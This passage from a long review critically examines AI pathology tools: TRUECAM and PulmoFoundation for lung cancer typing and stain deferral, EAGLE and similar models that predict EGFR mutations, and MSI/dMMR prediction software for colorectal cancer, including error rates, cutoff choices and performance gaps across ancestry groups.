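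| New patient | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.15 | Adenocarcinoma | Definite answer |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | Both | Abstention |
| C | 0.08 | 0.92 | Squamous | Definite answer |

If a new patient comes from the same pool as the 19, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of landing among the lowest 18, and whenever it does, the set contains the true type. This works even with a poor model, which will abstain more often. But if patient C has an adenocarcinoma, the method gives no warning.

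### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the earlier and new patients is equally likely. A new scanner, another laboratory's stain or a clinic with more poorly differentiated tumours can break that assumption. The guarantee is also an average, so a hospital could reach 95% coverage overall with 99% for easy tumours and far less for difficult ones.

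Definite answers can be wrong more often than the overall target suggests. A set with both types always counts as correct, so every permitted error falls on a patient who got a single answer. If software abstains on 60 of 100 patients and misclassifies five of the other 40, it meets a 95% target even though 12.5% of its definite answers are wrong.

TRUECAM did better than that. With Inception-v3 and a 95% target, it abstained on about 15 patients and cut the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than four. The unaided network was 84% accurate, which implies a test group of about 90 patients. TRUECAM therefore gave roughly 75 definite answers, and about 5% of them were wrong.

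With stricter targets, the software abstains more often. At the 99% target, a version without the tile filter still got 1.9% of its definite answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that this version gave about six more correct definite answers than a rival method, an increase of 23.4%. That implies about 32 correct answers in all, so the software abstained on around two-thirds of patients. The foundation models made fewer errors and abstained less.

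The guarantee does not hold for slides from outside the model's training. When half the patients had other cancers and TRUECAM's detector for such slides was off, coverage fell from 95% to 47.8%, as expected, because the list of possible answers did not include the right one for those patients. With the detector on, catching 99% of these slides meant also rejecting 39% of the lung cancers. TRUECAM can instead let some of the other cancers through and compensate by abstaining more often.

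Zhang and colleagues also left adenocarcinomas and squamous cell carcinomas of other organs out of their out-of-scope test, although these are the tumours most likely to be mistaken for lung cancer. The 631 patients in the test had cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye or womb. Metastases are common in practice, and Bernardi and colleagues found 62 among 420 lung biopsies after staining.

### PulmoFoundation's three workflows

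PulmoFoundation flags stains that a pathologist might not need. Guo, Zhang and colleagues built it by further training the foundation model Virchow2 on 39,503 slides (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). They then ran a silent trial on 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou.

The team defined three workflows in advance and set a minimum PPV for each. Two detect cancer, one in biopsies and one in frozen sections, which pathologists read during an operation. The third covers five stains on surgically removed tumours: TTF-1, napsin A and keratin 7, which favour adenocarcinoma, and p40 and p63.

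| Workflow | Confident prediction | Step it might spare | Minimum PPV | Share covered | PPV reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Malignant | Second pathologist's review | 0.99 | 68.8% of 250 cases | 1.000 |
| Frozen section | Malignant | Second pathologist's review | 0.99 | 83.0% of 271 cases | 0.991 |
| Stains | This stain will be positive | Ordering that stain | 0.95 for each stain | 44.5% of 726 orders | 0.966 |

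In the third workflow, about 323 stain orders qualified for deferral, and the prediction was wrong for about 11 of them.

The abstract calls the thresholds "pre-specified", but only the minimum PPVs were set in advance. For each task, the team chose the lowest score cutoff that met the minimum among these same patients, so the results were bound to pass. Blilie and colleagues' prostate threshold has a similar weakness. The biopsy result is also less certain than it looks, because finding no errors among 172 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%, which would miss the 0.99 target. Guo and colleagues call the cutoffs candidates for future use and recalibration elsewhere.

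The study also left out many of the hardest cases. It excluded 136 biopsies, over a third of those screened, because they had no definite diagnosis and no later surgical specimen to provide one, or because the patient was lost to follow-up. It also excluded 45 surgical cases because H&E alone was not enough for a diagnosis and stains were missing or inconclusive.

### Predicting a stain and doing without it

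Chatrian and colleagues' prostate software predicts whether a pathologist will order a stain, while PulmoFoundation predicts the stain's result. Neither prediction shows that the stain can be omitted, which requires evidence that patients get the same diagnosis without it. Nanfang's pathologists had all 726 stains when they made their diagnoses, and the study did not check what they would have concluded with fewer.

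Guo and colleagues accepted a lower standard for stains than for cancer detection because pathologists interpret the five stains together, so the others can partly compensate for an error in one. That argument is weaker when the software defers several stains for the same patient. If it misclassifies a squamous tumour as an adenocarcinoma, it may predict positive results for TTF-1, napsin A and keratin 7. The laboratory would then skip all three, and only the squamous markers could reveal the mistake.

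The workflow also defers only stains predicted to be positive. For a typical adenocarcinoma, that could leave the pathologist with a negative p40 and no positive stain to support the diagnosis. A negative p40 would also fit an unclassified tumour or a metastasis from another organ.

Some of the stains may have been unnecessary with or without AI. *Application of the 5th WHO Guidelines for the Diagnosis of Lung Carcinoma* compared a hospital's past testing with the WHO's more sparing approach. The average number of extra tests per biopsy fell from six to one, and the diagnosis stayed the same in 237 of 242 cases. Three squamous cell carcinomas became "not otherwise specified", and a neuroendocrine carcinoma also lost its specific diagnosis. PulmoFoundation's 44.5% would be more informative if it came from a comparison with a laboratory that already followed the WHO approach.

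The Nanfang team could use its existing slides to test the effect of omitting the stains that the software deferred. Pathologists would diagnose each tumour from the H&E slide, the AI result and the remaining stains. The researchers would then compare those diagnoses with the ones based on every stain.

### Whether doubt is a sound trigger

The AI's uncertainty is an efficient way to choose which patients' samples to stain. In the TRUECAM test with a 95% target, staining samples from only the uncertain patients would have meant testing about 15 people, or one in six, and most of the original errors would have been gone. Some of that gain came from the better underlying model, but the uncertain cases are clearly the ones to stain first.

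PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work, quotes Zhang as saying that the system can help handle clear-cut cases and pass uncertain ones to pathologists. The three or four remaining errors would then go unchecked, because the system was confident in them and nobody would stain those cases. Confident errors have also occurred elsewhere. Stains overturned ten definite readings in São Paulo, and Hetairos made high-confidence errors in brain tumours.

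A pathologist's review may not catch these errors either. Guo and colleagues had eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without PulmoFoundation, using H&E images alone. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the software. But the software was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final answer was the same wrong one. Without AI, the pathologist had been right in only 12 of those 93 readings and wrong in the other 81, so the main problem was that the same cases were difficult for both pathologists and software. The pathologists saw the software's answer but not its confidence, so the trial did not test whether a warning would have helped.

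A single p40 stain could be a cheap check on confident readings. If a laboratory used it on the roughly 75 cases where TRUECAM gave a definite answer, about half of them squamous, and it performed as well as in *Diagnostic Utility of Immunohistochemistry in Lung Carcinoma Subtyping*, it would probably contradict nearly all of the three or four errors and about two correct squamous readings. The laboratory would run about 20 stains for each error found. A larger panel is harder to justify on a small biopsy because, according to *Characterization of Nonsmall Cell Lung Carcinoma in Limited Biopsy Samples*, three or four antibodies often leave no tissue for molecular tests.

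The reason for the doubt should also determine which test comes next. If TRUECAM's set contains both lung cancer types, TTF-1 and p40 are the right stains. If TRUECAM flags the slide as out of scope, the tumour may have come from another organ, and the pathologist needs a broader panel and the patient's history.

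## Lung cancer mutations: predicting EGFR before sequencing

Once stains show that a lung cancer is an adenocarcinoma, doctors need to know whether it has a mutation that a drug can target. The most common one is in the gene *EGFR*. Many laboratories run a quick *EGFR* test before full sequencing, and both use tissue from the same small biopsy. A program called EAGLE predicts *EGFR* status from the H&E slide, so some patients could skip the quick test.

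### Why treatment waits for the result

*EGFR* encodes a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell, and some mutations leave it permanently switched on. Tyrosine kinase inhibitors (TKIs) block the signal and are the standard first treatment for advanced lung cancers with the common *EGFR* mutations. Patients without an *EGFR* mutation usually start with chemotherapy, immunotherapy or both. *Performance of Ultra-Rapid Idylla™ EGFR Mutation Test in Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* notes that doctors also need the test result after surgery for early-stage cancer, to decide on further treatment.

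A doctor cannot choose a drug from a prediction of "*EGFR*-mutant" alone, because the response also depends on the exact mutation. Park, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, explain that L858R and exon 19 deletions account for 80–90% of *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer and respond well to TKIs. Exon 20 insertions resist the older TKIs but respond to antibodies against the receptor.

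EAGLE's developers tested it at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which uses a rapid test called Idylla. A technician scrapes tissue from unstained sections into a cartridge, and a machine extracts the DNA and uses PCR to look for a fixed list of *EGFR* mutations. The hospital's sequencing panel, MSK-IMPACT, covers up to 505 genes. The median time from registering a sample for molecular testing to getting a result was about two days for Idylla and 18 days for MSK-IMPACT.

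With the rapid test, patients with a mutation at the centre described in *Contribution of the IdyllaTM System to Improving the Therapeutic Care of Patients* started TKIs an average of two weeks earlier than if they had waited for sequencing. But the test uses up tissue. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) estimate that up to a quarter of cases in the usual workflow end up unsuitable for sequencing.

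### What the rapid test misses

Campanella and colleagues compared the rapid test with sequencing of the same tissue block in 1,685 patients. Its sensitivity was 0.918, its specificity 0.993, its PPV 0.988 and its NPV 0.954. These rates imply that about 620 patients had a mutation and that the rapid test missed about 50 of them, so roughly one in 22 of its negative results was wrong.

The rapid test has this weakness mostly because PCR finds only the mutations it targets. It misses many exon 20 insertions, some unusual exon 19 deletions, and some changes that affect two neighbouring letters of DNA. If software correctly predicts one of these mutations, the rapid test may give a false negative and make the prediction look wrong. Sequencing is the better check for a positive prediction, though it takes longer.

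The comparison included only patients whose sequencing had succeeded. It cannot show how the rapid test performs on samples too small to sequence.

### How accurate EAGLE is

EAGLE uses the foundation model Prov-GigaPath, as Hetairos does for brain tumours. Hetairos uses that model's features unchanged, but to build EAGLE, Campanella and colleagues retrained the whole network to recognise *EGFR* mutations, using 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering. The labels came from sequencing, so EAGLE did not learn to miss the mutations that the rapid test misses.

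| Test slides | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, all | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| – from the original lung tumour | – | 0.90 |
| – from metastases | – | 0.75 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 294 | 0.870–0.884, depending on the scanner |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

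The paper gives an overall external AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides, but about 500 of these are repeat scans of the Mount Sinai slides. The two European hospitals, where EAGLE did worst, contribute few cases.

Metastases were harder to classify, and the difficulty varied by site. In a later set of slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the AUC was 0.83 for metastases in the liver, 0.79 in the brain, 0.74 in lymph nodes and 0.71 in bone. Metastases can look different from the original tumour, and doctors often sample them after treatment has changed the cancer. These samples also contained less tissue on average, and EAGLE generally did better with more tissue. The team therefore limited its proposal to samples from the original tumour.

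When EAGLE gave a high score to a tumour without an *EGFR* mutation, sequencing often found a related change, such as an *ERBB2* insertion, a *MET* mutation or a *ROS1* fusion. EAGLE seems to detect an appearance that several of these tumours share. An *EGFR* drug could be the wrong choice for such a patient, but sequencing may still find a change that another drug targets. Many of the *EGFR* mutations to which EAGLE gave low scores were in samples of loose cells, samples that were mostly blood, or tumours with an unusual appearance.

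### Two cutoffs, three outcomes

Campanella and colleagues propose using EAGLE's score, which runs from 0 to 1, to decide who gets the rapid test:

1. If the score is below a low cutoff, the laboratory treats the sample as negative and skips the test.
2. If it is above a high cutoff, the laboratory treats the sample as positive and skips the test.
3. If it is in between, the laboratory runs the rapid test.

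The EAGLE researchers chose three pairs of cutoffs using 374 earlier samples, then kept them fixed for a silent trial from May to August 2024. This design is stronger than that of Blilie and colleagues, who chose their cutoffs for prostate biopsies on the same cases they used to report their result. In the trial, EAGLE's AUC was 0.890 on the 197 samples from primary tumours.

| Low and high cutoffs | Stage | Rapid tests avoided | NPV | PPV |
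|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 (conservative) | Earlier samples | 25% | 0.954 | 0.991 |
| | Silent trial | 18% | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| 0.023 and 0.997 (intermediate) | Earlier samples | 39% | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| | Silent trial | 37% | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| 0.038 and 0.995 (liberal) | Earlier samples | 43% | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| | Silent trial | 43% | 0.963 | 0.984 |

The reduction in rapid tests held up in the trial with the liberal cutoffs but fell from 25% to 18% with the conservative ones. Both percentages exclude metastases. Of all 315 samples the trial processed, the liberal cutoffs would have avoided the rapid test for about 27% and the conservative cutoffs for 11%.

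The silent trial's reported rates are consistent with 65 patients having a mutation. The workflow would have missed four of them with the conservative cutoffs and five with the liberal ones. The rapid test alone, at its usual sensitivity, would also have missed about five. These numbers are too small to show reliably whether one approach is safer. The paper's confidence intervals for PPV don't help, because they are identical to those for NPV and sometimes exclude the reported PPV.

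The NPV and PPV in the table also describe the whole workflow, including the patients who still had the rapid test. With the conservative cutoffs, that was 82% of them, so the results were bound to be close to the rapid test's own. The error rate among the patients who would have skipped the rapid test is more relevant. With the liberal cutoffs, there were 85 of these patients, and the published rates are compatible with all five missed mutations being in this group or none. If all five were, at least 6% of EAGLE's negative predictions were wrong, and if none were, EAGLE missed no mutations.

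### After the skipped test

Campanella and colleagues still require sequencing after a positive prediction, before the patient starts a TKI, because EAGLE cannot tell apart mutations that need different drugs. The second step of their rule, in which a high EAGLE score replaces the rapid test, can therefore delay treatment. A patient with a common mutation can get a positive result from the rapid test in about two days, but has to wait about 18 days for sequencing if the test is skipped.

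It would make more sense to skip the rapid test only when the score is very low. Patients with a very high score would have the rapid test first, since they have the most to gain from a quick answer. If it were negative, the laboratory could prioritise the sample for sequencing, in case the tumour has a mutation that PCR misses. Skipping the test only for low scores would save fewer rapid tests, but Campanella and colleagues do not report how many are saved at each end of the score range.

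The paper gives no equally explicit rule for negative predictions. All the patients in the silent trial had sequencing, and the workflow is meant to leave more tissue for it, so most patients with a negative prediction would presumably be sequenced too. Sequencing would then reveal a missed mutation about two and a half weeks later, but if it failed, the mistake could go unnoticed.

The team also suggests a riskier use in hospitals that have no rapid test. Patients there with a negative prediction could start chemotherapy or immunotherapy much earlier, without waiting for sequencing. These hospitals would rely on EAGLE alone, and the NPVs in the table would not apply to them. A patient with a missed mutation could start the wrong treatment before the sequencing result arrived. The team says such hospitals would need a separate silent trial.

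EMJ's *AI Pathology Transforms NSCLC Molecular Triage* describes a similar idea for another program, which had an AUC of 0.87 for *EGFR* in 968 samples. Doctors could use its negative predictions to prioritise patients for immunotherapy before surgery. That treatment is generally an option only for tumours without certain mutations, so the plan's safety depends on the program's negative predictive value at a chosen cutoff, which an AUC does not provide.

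### An outside test in Boston

Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, 432 of whom had an *EGFR* mutation. They also tested DeepGEM, which Zhao, Xiong and colleagues had developed with data from 16 Chinese hospitals (*Deep learning using histological images for gene mutation prediction in lung cancer*, 2025). Rakaee's team first ran both programs on the public collection and reproduced their published accuracy, so faulty installation is unlikely to explain the team's later results.

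| Group | Patients or samples | EAGLE, AUC | DeepGEM, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana-Farber, all | 1,759 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| – Asian ancestry | About 95 | 0.68 (0.55–0.78) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) |
| – samples from the pleura, the lining around the lung | 100 | 0.66 | – |
| European trial | 339 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

EAGLE's AUC was above 0.80 in most other ancestry groups. DeepGEM did barely better than chance in Asian patients, although its developers had trained it on patients in China. In *Study Shows AI-Based Method Predicts Gene Mutation, Distribution*, Gebhart reports that one of those developers, Shan Xiong, said it performed well across racial backgrounds. In Zhao and colleagues' own study, its AUC for *EGFR* was 0.91 even in lymph node metastases, but those samples came from the hospital that supplied the training data.

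Training DeepGEM on patients of similar ancestry evidently did not prevent its performance from dropping on slides from another hospital. Rakaee and colleagues think its main weakness is that it relies on fixed features from a foundation model, while EAGLE's developers retrained the whole network. That is plausible, but the programs also differ in training data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

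EAGLE's lower AUC in Asian patients is harder to explain. About 63% of them had an *EGFR* mutation, compared with 25% of the whole group. When the researchers compared samples with the same proportion of mutations, the AUC was still lower in Asian patients (0.67) than in European patients (0.83), as expected, because the AUC does not directly depend on how common the mutation is. The matching did not account for differences in sample type. Park and colleagues' program also had a lower AUC on Korean samples (0.80) than on American ones (0.88), and they point out that more of the Korean samples were biopsies.

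EAGLE's false positives suggest another possibility. If Asian patients without an *EGFR* mutation more often have one of the related changes, such as a *ROS1* fusion, their tumours would be harder to tell from *EGFR*-mutant ones. The Boston study did not test this. The section on colorectal cancer discusses the wider problem of predictions that depend on features associated with a mutation rather than on the mutation itself.

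Rakaee and colleagues also applied the two-cutoff rule, with cutoffs of 0.03 and 0.95, and report that it could avoid up to 57% of rapid tests. The NPV was 0.95, the same as the rapid test's in New York, but the sensitivity was only 0.84, so the workflow would have missed about 69 of the 432 mutations. A test with the New York sensitivity of 0.918 would have missed about 35. The NPVs match only because mutations were less common in Boston. A laboratory that wants to avoid missing treatable patients should therefore set a minimum sensitivity as well as a minimum NPV.

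### One cutoff for everyone

Even if a program were equally accurate in all groups, its negative predictions at the same cutoff would be less reliable in groups where EGFR mutations are more common. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a program they trained on 11,894 slides. At a cutoff with 90% sensitivity and 73% specificity, the negative predictive value was 96.2% if 22.7% of patients had a mutation, a rate they consider typical of North America. It fell to 88.0% if half the patients had one, as in many Asian populations.

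The table shows what this means for 100 patients. The last two rows repeat the calculation with the mutation rate among Dana-Farber's Asian patients. The final row also lowers the AUC to 0.68. It assumes that scores for patients with and without a mutation follow bell curves of equal width, and that the cutoff still gives a negative result for 73% of patients without a mutation.

| Patients with a mutation | Accuracy | Called negative | Of these, have a mutation |
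|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 100 | As published | 59 | 2 (4%) |
| 50 of 100 | As published | 42 | 5 (12%) |
| 63 of 100 | As published | 33 | 6 (19%) |
| 63 of 100 | AUC of 0.68 | 57 | 30 (53%) |

The last row is a hypothetical example. The AUC does not show whether the errors at a given cutoff are mostly false positives or false negatives. If Asian patients' scores were shifted upwards, a single cutoff would produce more false positives and fewer false negatives. But if the cutoff worked as in the example, about half of the patients with a mutation would receive a negative prediction, in the group most likely to benefit from the drug.

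Using two cutoffs may reduce the harm. If tumours the program cannot classify score between the cutoffs, those patients get the rapid test, and the only drawback is that fewer rapid tests are avoided. The rule fails when scores are both extreme and wrong, and the Boston study does not report how often that happened in each group.

The laboratory knows which samples are pleural, so it can run the rapid test on all of them. Ancestry is harder to account for, because Rakaee and colleagues inferred it from the sequencing data, which a hospital would not yet have when it used the prediction. A hospital with many Asian patients could instead check the program's sensitivity on its own past cases. It would need about 140 Asian patients with a mutation, compared with the 60 at Dana-Farber, to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points.

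### Deferring tests when the software is confident

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model*, suggest that laboratories could defer routine confirmatory tests in high-confidence cases. They trained their system, STAMP, on tissue sections with gene activity measured at many spots. They used about 1.8 million pairs of image tiles and gene activity profiles to adjust the foundation model Virchow2 so that its features would better reflect gene activity.

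The extra training raised the AUC for *EGFR* only slightly, from 0.802 to 0.828 on internal cases and from 0.801 to 0.819 on external ones. For mutations in general, Zhou and colleagues say STAMP is meant to help send likely carriers for sequencing sooner, not to replace it.

The prospective test of the deferral rule covered antibody stains but not *EGFR*. For each stain, it used two cutoffs intended to give no errors on past cases and applied them to new patients.

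| Stain | Tests that could be skipped | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napsin A (lung) | 45.3% | 9 | 0 |
| TTF-1 (lung) | 29.7% | 0 | 0 |
| p40 (lung) | 44.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Oestrogen receptor (breast) | 25.6% | 5 | 0 |
| Progesterone receptor (breast) | 25.4% | 3 | 2 |
| HER2 (breast) | 47.7% | 0 | 5 |

Four of the six pairs of cutoffs produced errors on new patients. A wrong napsin A prediction might do little harm if TTF-1 and p40 gave a clear answer, but a false negative for the oestrogen receptor could lead to a patient missing hormone treatment. Zhou and colleagues suggest stricter cutoffs for the stains with errors, which would save fewer tests and would again need checking on new patients. STAMP's AUC is lower for *EGFR* than for any of the three lung stains, so similar cutoffs would need a prospective test before anyone could assume they were safe.

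### Patients who get no test

An imperfect prediction from these programs could be an improvement for patients who would otherwise be treated without test results. Campanella and colleagues cite figures showing that 24–28% of lung cancer patients in the United States do not get *EGFR* testing, and testing is rarer in many other countries. In a survey covering 90 countries, cited by Rakaee and colleagues, more than 40% of clinicians said they had treated patients before biomarker results were available.

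How much Park and colleagues' program would help depends on how its results are used. Suppose a health system has 1,000 untested patients, 227 of them with an *EGFR* mutation, and can afford to sequence only 412. At the cutoff described above, the program would flag that many.

| Approach | Patients sequenced | Mutations found, of 227 |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 0 |
| Sequence 412 patients at random | 412 | 94 |
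| Sequence the 412 whom the software flags | 412 | 204 |
| Sequence everyone | 1,000 | 227 |

These figures assume that sequencing always works and finds every mutation. They still show that software could more than double the number of mutations found with the same budget. Using the software would also leave 23 patients with a mutation untested, which is a loss only if they would otherwise have had the test. The software could therefore help patients in a hospital that does little sequencing and harm some in a hospital that already sequences everyone.

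The example also overstates how well the software would perform in practice. Four-fifths of the slides used came from surgery, while patients with advanced cancer usually have only a biopsy. On biopsies, specificity fell to 58% at the same 90% sensitivity, so the health system would have to sequence about 530 patients to find the same number of mutations. A third of the slides also came from lung cancers other than adenocarcinoma, which rarely have *EGFR* mutations and are easier to rule out. On adenocarcinomas alone, the AUC was 0.880 instead of 0.905.

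Other programs would find far fewer mutations. *Validation of H&E-based Laboratory Development Test Model Predicting Molecular Alterations* (Ingale, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American company Tempus, intended to prioritise lung cancer patients for sequencing. At its chosen cutoff, it had a specificity of 83.6% for *EGFR* but a sensitivity of only 45.5%. About 13% of the 510 patients had an *EGFR* mutation. A positive prediction would raise the chance of a mutation to about 29%, and a negative one would lower it only to about 9%. A positive prediction is therefore a reason to order sequencing promptly, but a negative one doesn't justify skipping it. Everyone on the team had worked for Tempus, which also sells the sequencing test.

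A prediction alone is also a poor basis for giving a TKI. With Park and colleagues' cutoff and a North American mutation rate, only half of the flagged patients would have a mutation. A higher cutoff would raise that proportion, but it would miss more patients with mutations and still not identify the kind of mutation.

How much the software helps untested patients also depends on why they were not tested. If the doctor did not order the test, a flag in the pathology report could prompt one at little cost. If the hospital cannot afford sequencing, it may not have a slide scanner either. If the biopsy contained too little tumour, the laboratory cannot confirm the flag without another sample. The software is also least reliable on these small samples. Park and colleagues' program had an AUC of 0.73 on 42 fine-needle samples, and EAGLE's low scores for *EGFR*-mutant tumours often came from samples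 with little tumour tissue. All the patients in these studies had enough tissue for a genetic test, so the results may overstate how well the software would work for patients who could not have one.

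## Colorectal cancer: mismatch repair prediction and misleading correlations

Some bowel cancers have lost the system that corrects copying errors in DNA. Many have a recognisable appearance, so they are easier for software to identify than *EGFR*-mutant lung cancers. One company sells a program that rules the defect out, and another proposes replacing the laboratory test. Research on these tumours also shows that a program can be accurate overall while detecting something other than the marker it is meant to predict.

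### What mismatch repair does

When a cell copies its DNA, it is prone to adding or dropping letters in microsatellites, stretches where a motif of one to six letters repeats many times. Two pairs of proteins, MLH1 with PMS2 and MSH2 with MSH6, correct these errors. When this system fails, a tumour has mismatch repair deficiency (dMMR) and its microsatellites change length, which is called microsatellite instability (MSI). *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (Popa, Șiancu and colleagues, 2026) puts the mutation rate of these tumours at 10 to 100 times that of other colorectal cancers.

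The defect affects treatment because these cancers respond unusually well to checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues, 2025) cites response rates of about 50% in metastatic disease and up to 100% in early-stage disease.

Mismatch repair deficiency can also be a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited fault in one of the repair genes that raises the risk of several cancers. About 3% of colorectal cancers are MSI tumours linked to Lynch syndrome, according to *The Heterogeneity of Mucinous Colorectal Adenocarcinoma*. In another 10–12%, methylation has switched off the *MLH1* gene in the tumour. A *BRAF* mutation helps to tell the two apart, because it is common in the acquired form and uncommon in Lynch syndrome (*State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype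 Prediction*, 2026). If a laboratory misses the defect, the patient may lose a treatment option and relatives may not learn of their own risk.

### How IHC and PCR detect it

For IHC, the laboratory stains four sections, one for each protein. If a stain marks the nuclei of nearby normal cells but not those of the tumour cells, the tumour has lost that protein. In the classic pattern, both proteins in a pair are missing.

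PCR instead tests for the consequence by copying selected microsatellites and measuring their length. According to *Resistance to immune checkpoint inhibitors in colorectal cancer*, a tumour usually counts as MSI if at least two markers differ from the patient's healthy tissue, or if at least three look unstable when no healthy tissue is available.

IHC and PCR agree in more than 98% of colorectal cancers, according to *Testing deficient mismatch repair and microsatellite instability*, the German version of a review. The English version, *Testing for deficient mismatch repair and microsatellite instability*, gives several reasons why PCR may miss a tumour that IHC detects. The sample may contain too few tumour cells, or the cancer may be so early that its microsatellites have barely changed. Tumours with faults in *MSH6* or *PMS2* also tend to have less microsatellite instability.

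Other laboratories find much more disagreement. Nádorvári, Kenessey and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of standard mismatch repair deficiency and microsatellite instability tests*, found that the two tests disagreed in 19.3% of 703 cancers of various types. The rate did not depend on tumour type, so the mix of cancers does not explain the difference. Even 2% disagreement matters when judging software, because it amounts to 20 patients in 1,000, more than the number of dMMR cases the programs below would miss. Some of the programs' apparent errors may be errors in the reference standard.

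### MSIntuit: ruling the defect out

Pathologists have long known that dMMR tumours often contain many lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), pools of mucus, or solid sheets of poorly differentiated cells. MSIntuit, from the French company Owkin, uses such features to identify patients who do not need the laboratory test. It scores every tile and bases its result on the ten highest and ten lowest scores. The result is either "MSS-AI", which means the tumour is microsatellite stable and needs no further test, or "Undetermined", which leads to IHC or PCR.

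Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, tested MSIntuit on slides from 600 consecutive French patients, using two scanners for each slide. For each scanner, they used 30 dMMR tumours to set the threshold at the point where MSIntuit missed one of them, then ran the software on the remaining slides.

| Scanner | dMMR tumours | Missed | Other tumours | Correctly ruled out |
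|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventana DP200 | 83 | 2 | 454 | 208 |
| Philips UFS | 86 | 4 | 468 | 218 |

The paper reports sensitivities of 0.98 and 0.96 and specificities of 0.46 and 0.47, which it describes as ruling out almost half of the patients without MSI. The share of all tests avoided is lower, at 37–39%, because dMMR tumours and slides with too little tumour still need the laboratory test.

A pathologist who reviewed the four missed tumours found well-formed glands and none of the features associated with MSI. MSIntuit also detected only about 70% of tumours that had lost MSH6 alone, although there were fewer than ten cases of such unusual protein loss. According to the German review, unusual staining patterns are especially often linked to Lynch syndrome. The software may therefore miss hereditary cases more often than its overall sensitivity suggests.

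### PANProfiler: replacing the test

PANProfiler Colorectal, from the British company Panakeia, reports a tumour as "Stable", "Unstable" or "Indeterminate". Only indeterminate tumours would go on to a laboratory test. PANProfiler uses two cutoffs, as EAGLE does for *EGFR*, and uses attention to combine tile features.

Bass and colleagues tested it on 3,576 slides from 1,243 patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Many of the researchers worked for Panakeia, but University of Leeds staff scored the results, and the company's analysts never saw the reference results.

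| Result of standard testing | "Unstable" | "Stable" | "Indeterminate" | Total slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dMMR or MSI | 372 | 30 | 82 | 484 |
| Neither | 161 | 2,532 | 399 | 3,092 |

These counts follow from the published percentages. The software gave a definite answer for 86.6% of slides. Among those, its sensitivity was 92.5% and its specificity 94.0%. However, 30% of the "Unstable" results were wrong, which is a serious weakness in software meant to replace the test used to decide who can have immunotherapy.

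The 86.6% may also be too high an estimate for a new hospital. Leeds supplied 3,124 of the slides from only 791 patients, so many patients counted several times. In Northern Ireland, with one slide per patient, the software gave a definite result for only 71% of patients. Both sites had their own thresholds, set on separate local cases. Wales had too few slides to set its own, and there the software misclassified 8 of 40 stable tumours as unstable.

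Bass and colleagues suggest that PANProfiler's performance is comparable to that of standard tests, citing sensitivities of 91–93% and specificities of 79–83% for IHC and PCR. Those figures come from a review of Lynch syndrome testing, which measured how well the tests identify people with an inherited mutation. In that review, a tumour with acquired dMMR counts as a false positive even if the stain is accurate. PANProfiler was assessed on detecting dMMR of either kind, which is easier, so the comparison does not show that it is as good as the laboratory tests.

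### Missed cases per 1,000 patients

A third program, Deepath-MSI, is designed to rule out dMMR in many more patients than MSIntuit does. In *Deepath-MSI*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested it on 2,236 consecutive surgical cases in Shanghai, using a threshold fixed beforehand. It detected 105 of 111 dMMR tumours (94.6% sensitivity) and had a specificity of 90.7%.

The table applies each program's error rates to 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have dMMR. This 15% rate is realistic for patients having surgery. Popa and colleagues report dMMR in up to 20% of stage II cancers, 12–15% of stage III cancers and 4–5% of metastatic cancers.

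| Use of the software | Laboratory tests avoided | dMMR tumours missed | Tumours wrongly reported as dMMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSIntuit, to rule out | About 400 | 4–7 | 0 |
| Deepath-MSI, to rule out | About 780 | 8 | 0 |
| PANProfiler, to rule out | About 705 | 9 | 0 |
| PANProfiler, to replace the test | About 865 | 9 | 44 |

The calculation assumes that the laboratory test is always right and that PANProfiler's rates per slide also hold per patient. It leaves out slides that fail a quality check.

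PANProfiler misses the same nine tumours in both uses. There is a strong case for confirming every "Unstable" result, because about 160 extra tests would prevent 44 false diagnoses of dMMR, or roughly one for every four tests.

Confirmatory testing is even more important in metastatic disease. If 50 of 1,000 patients have dMMR and the error rates stay the same, PANProfiler would correctly report about 38 tumours as unstable and wrongly report about 49. More than half of the patients with a positive result could then receive immunotherapy for a defect their tumours do not have.

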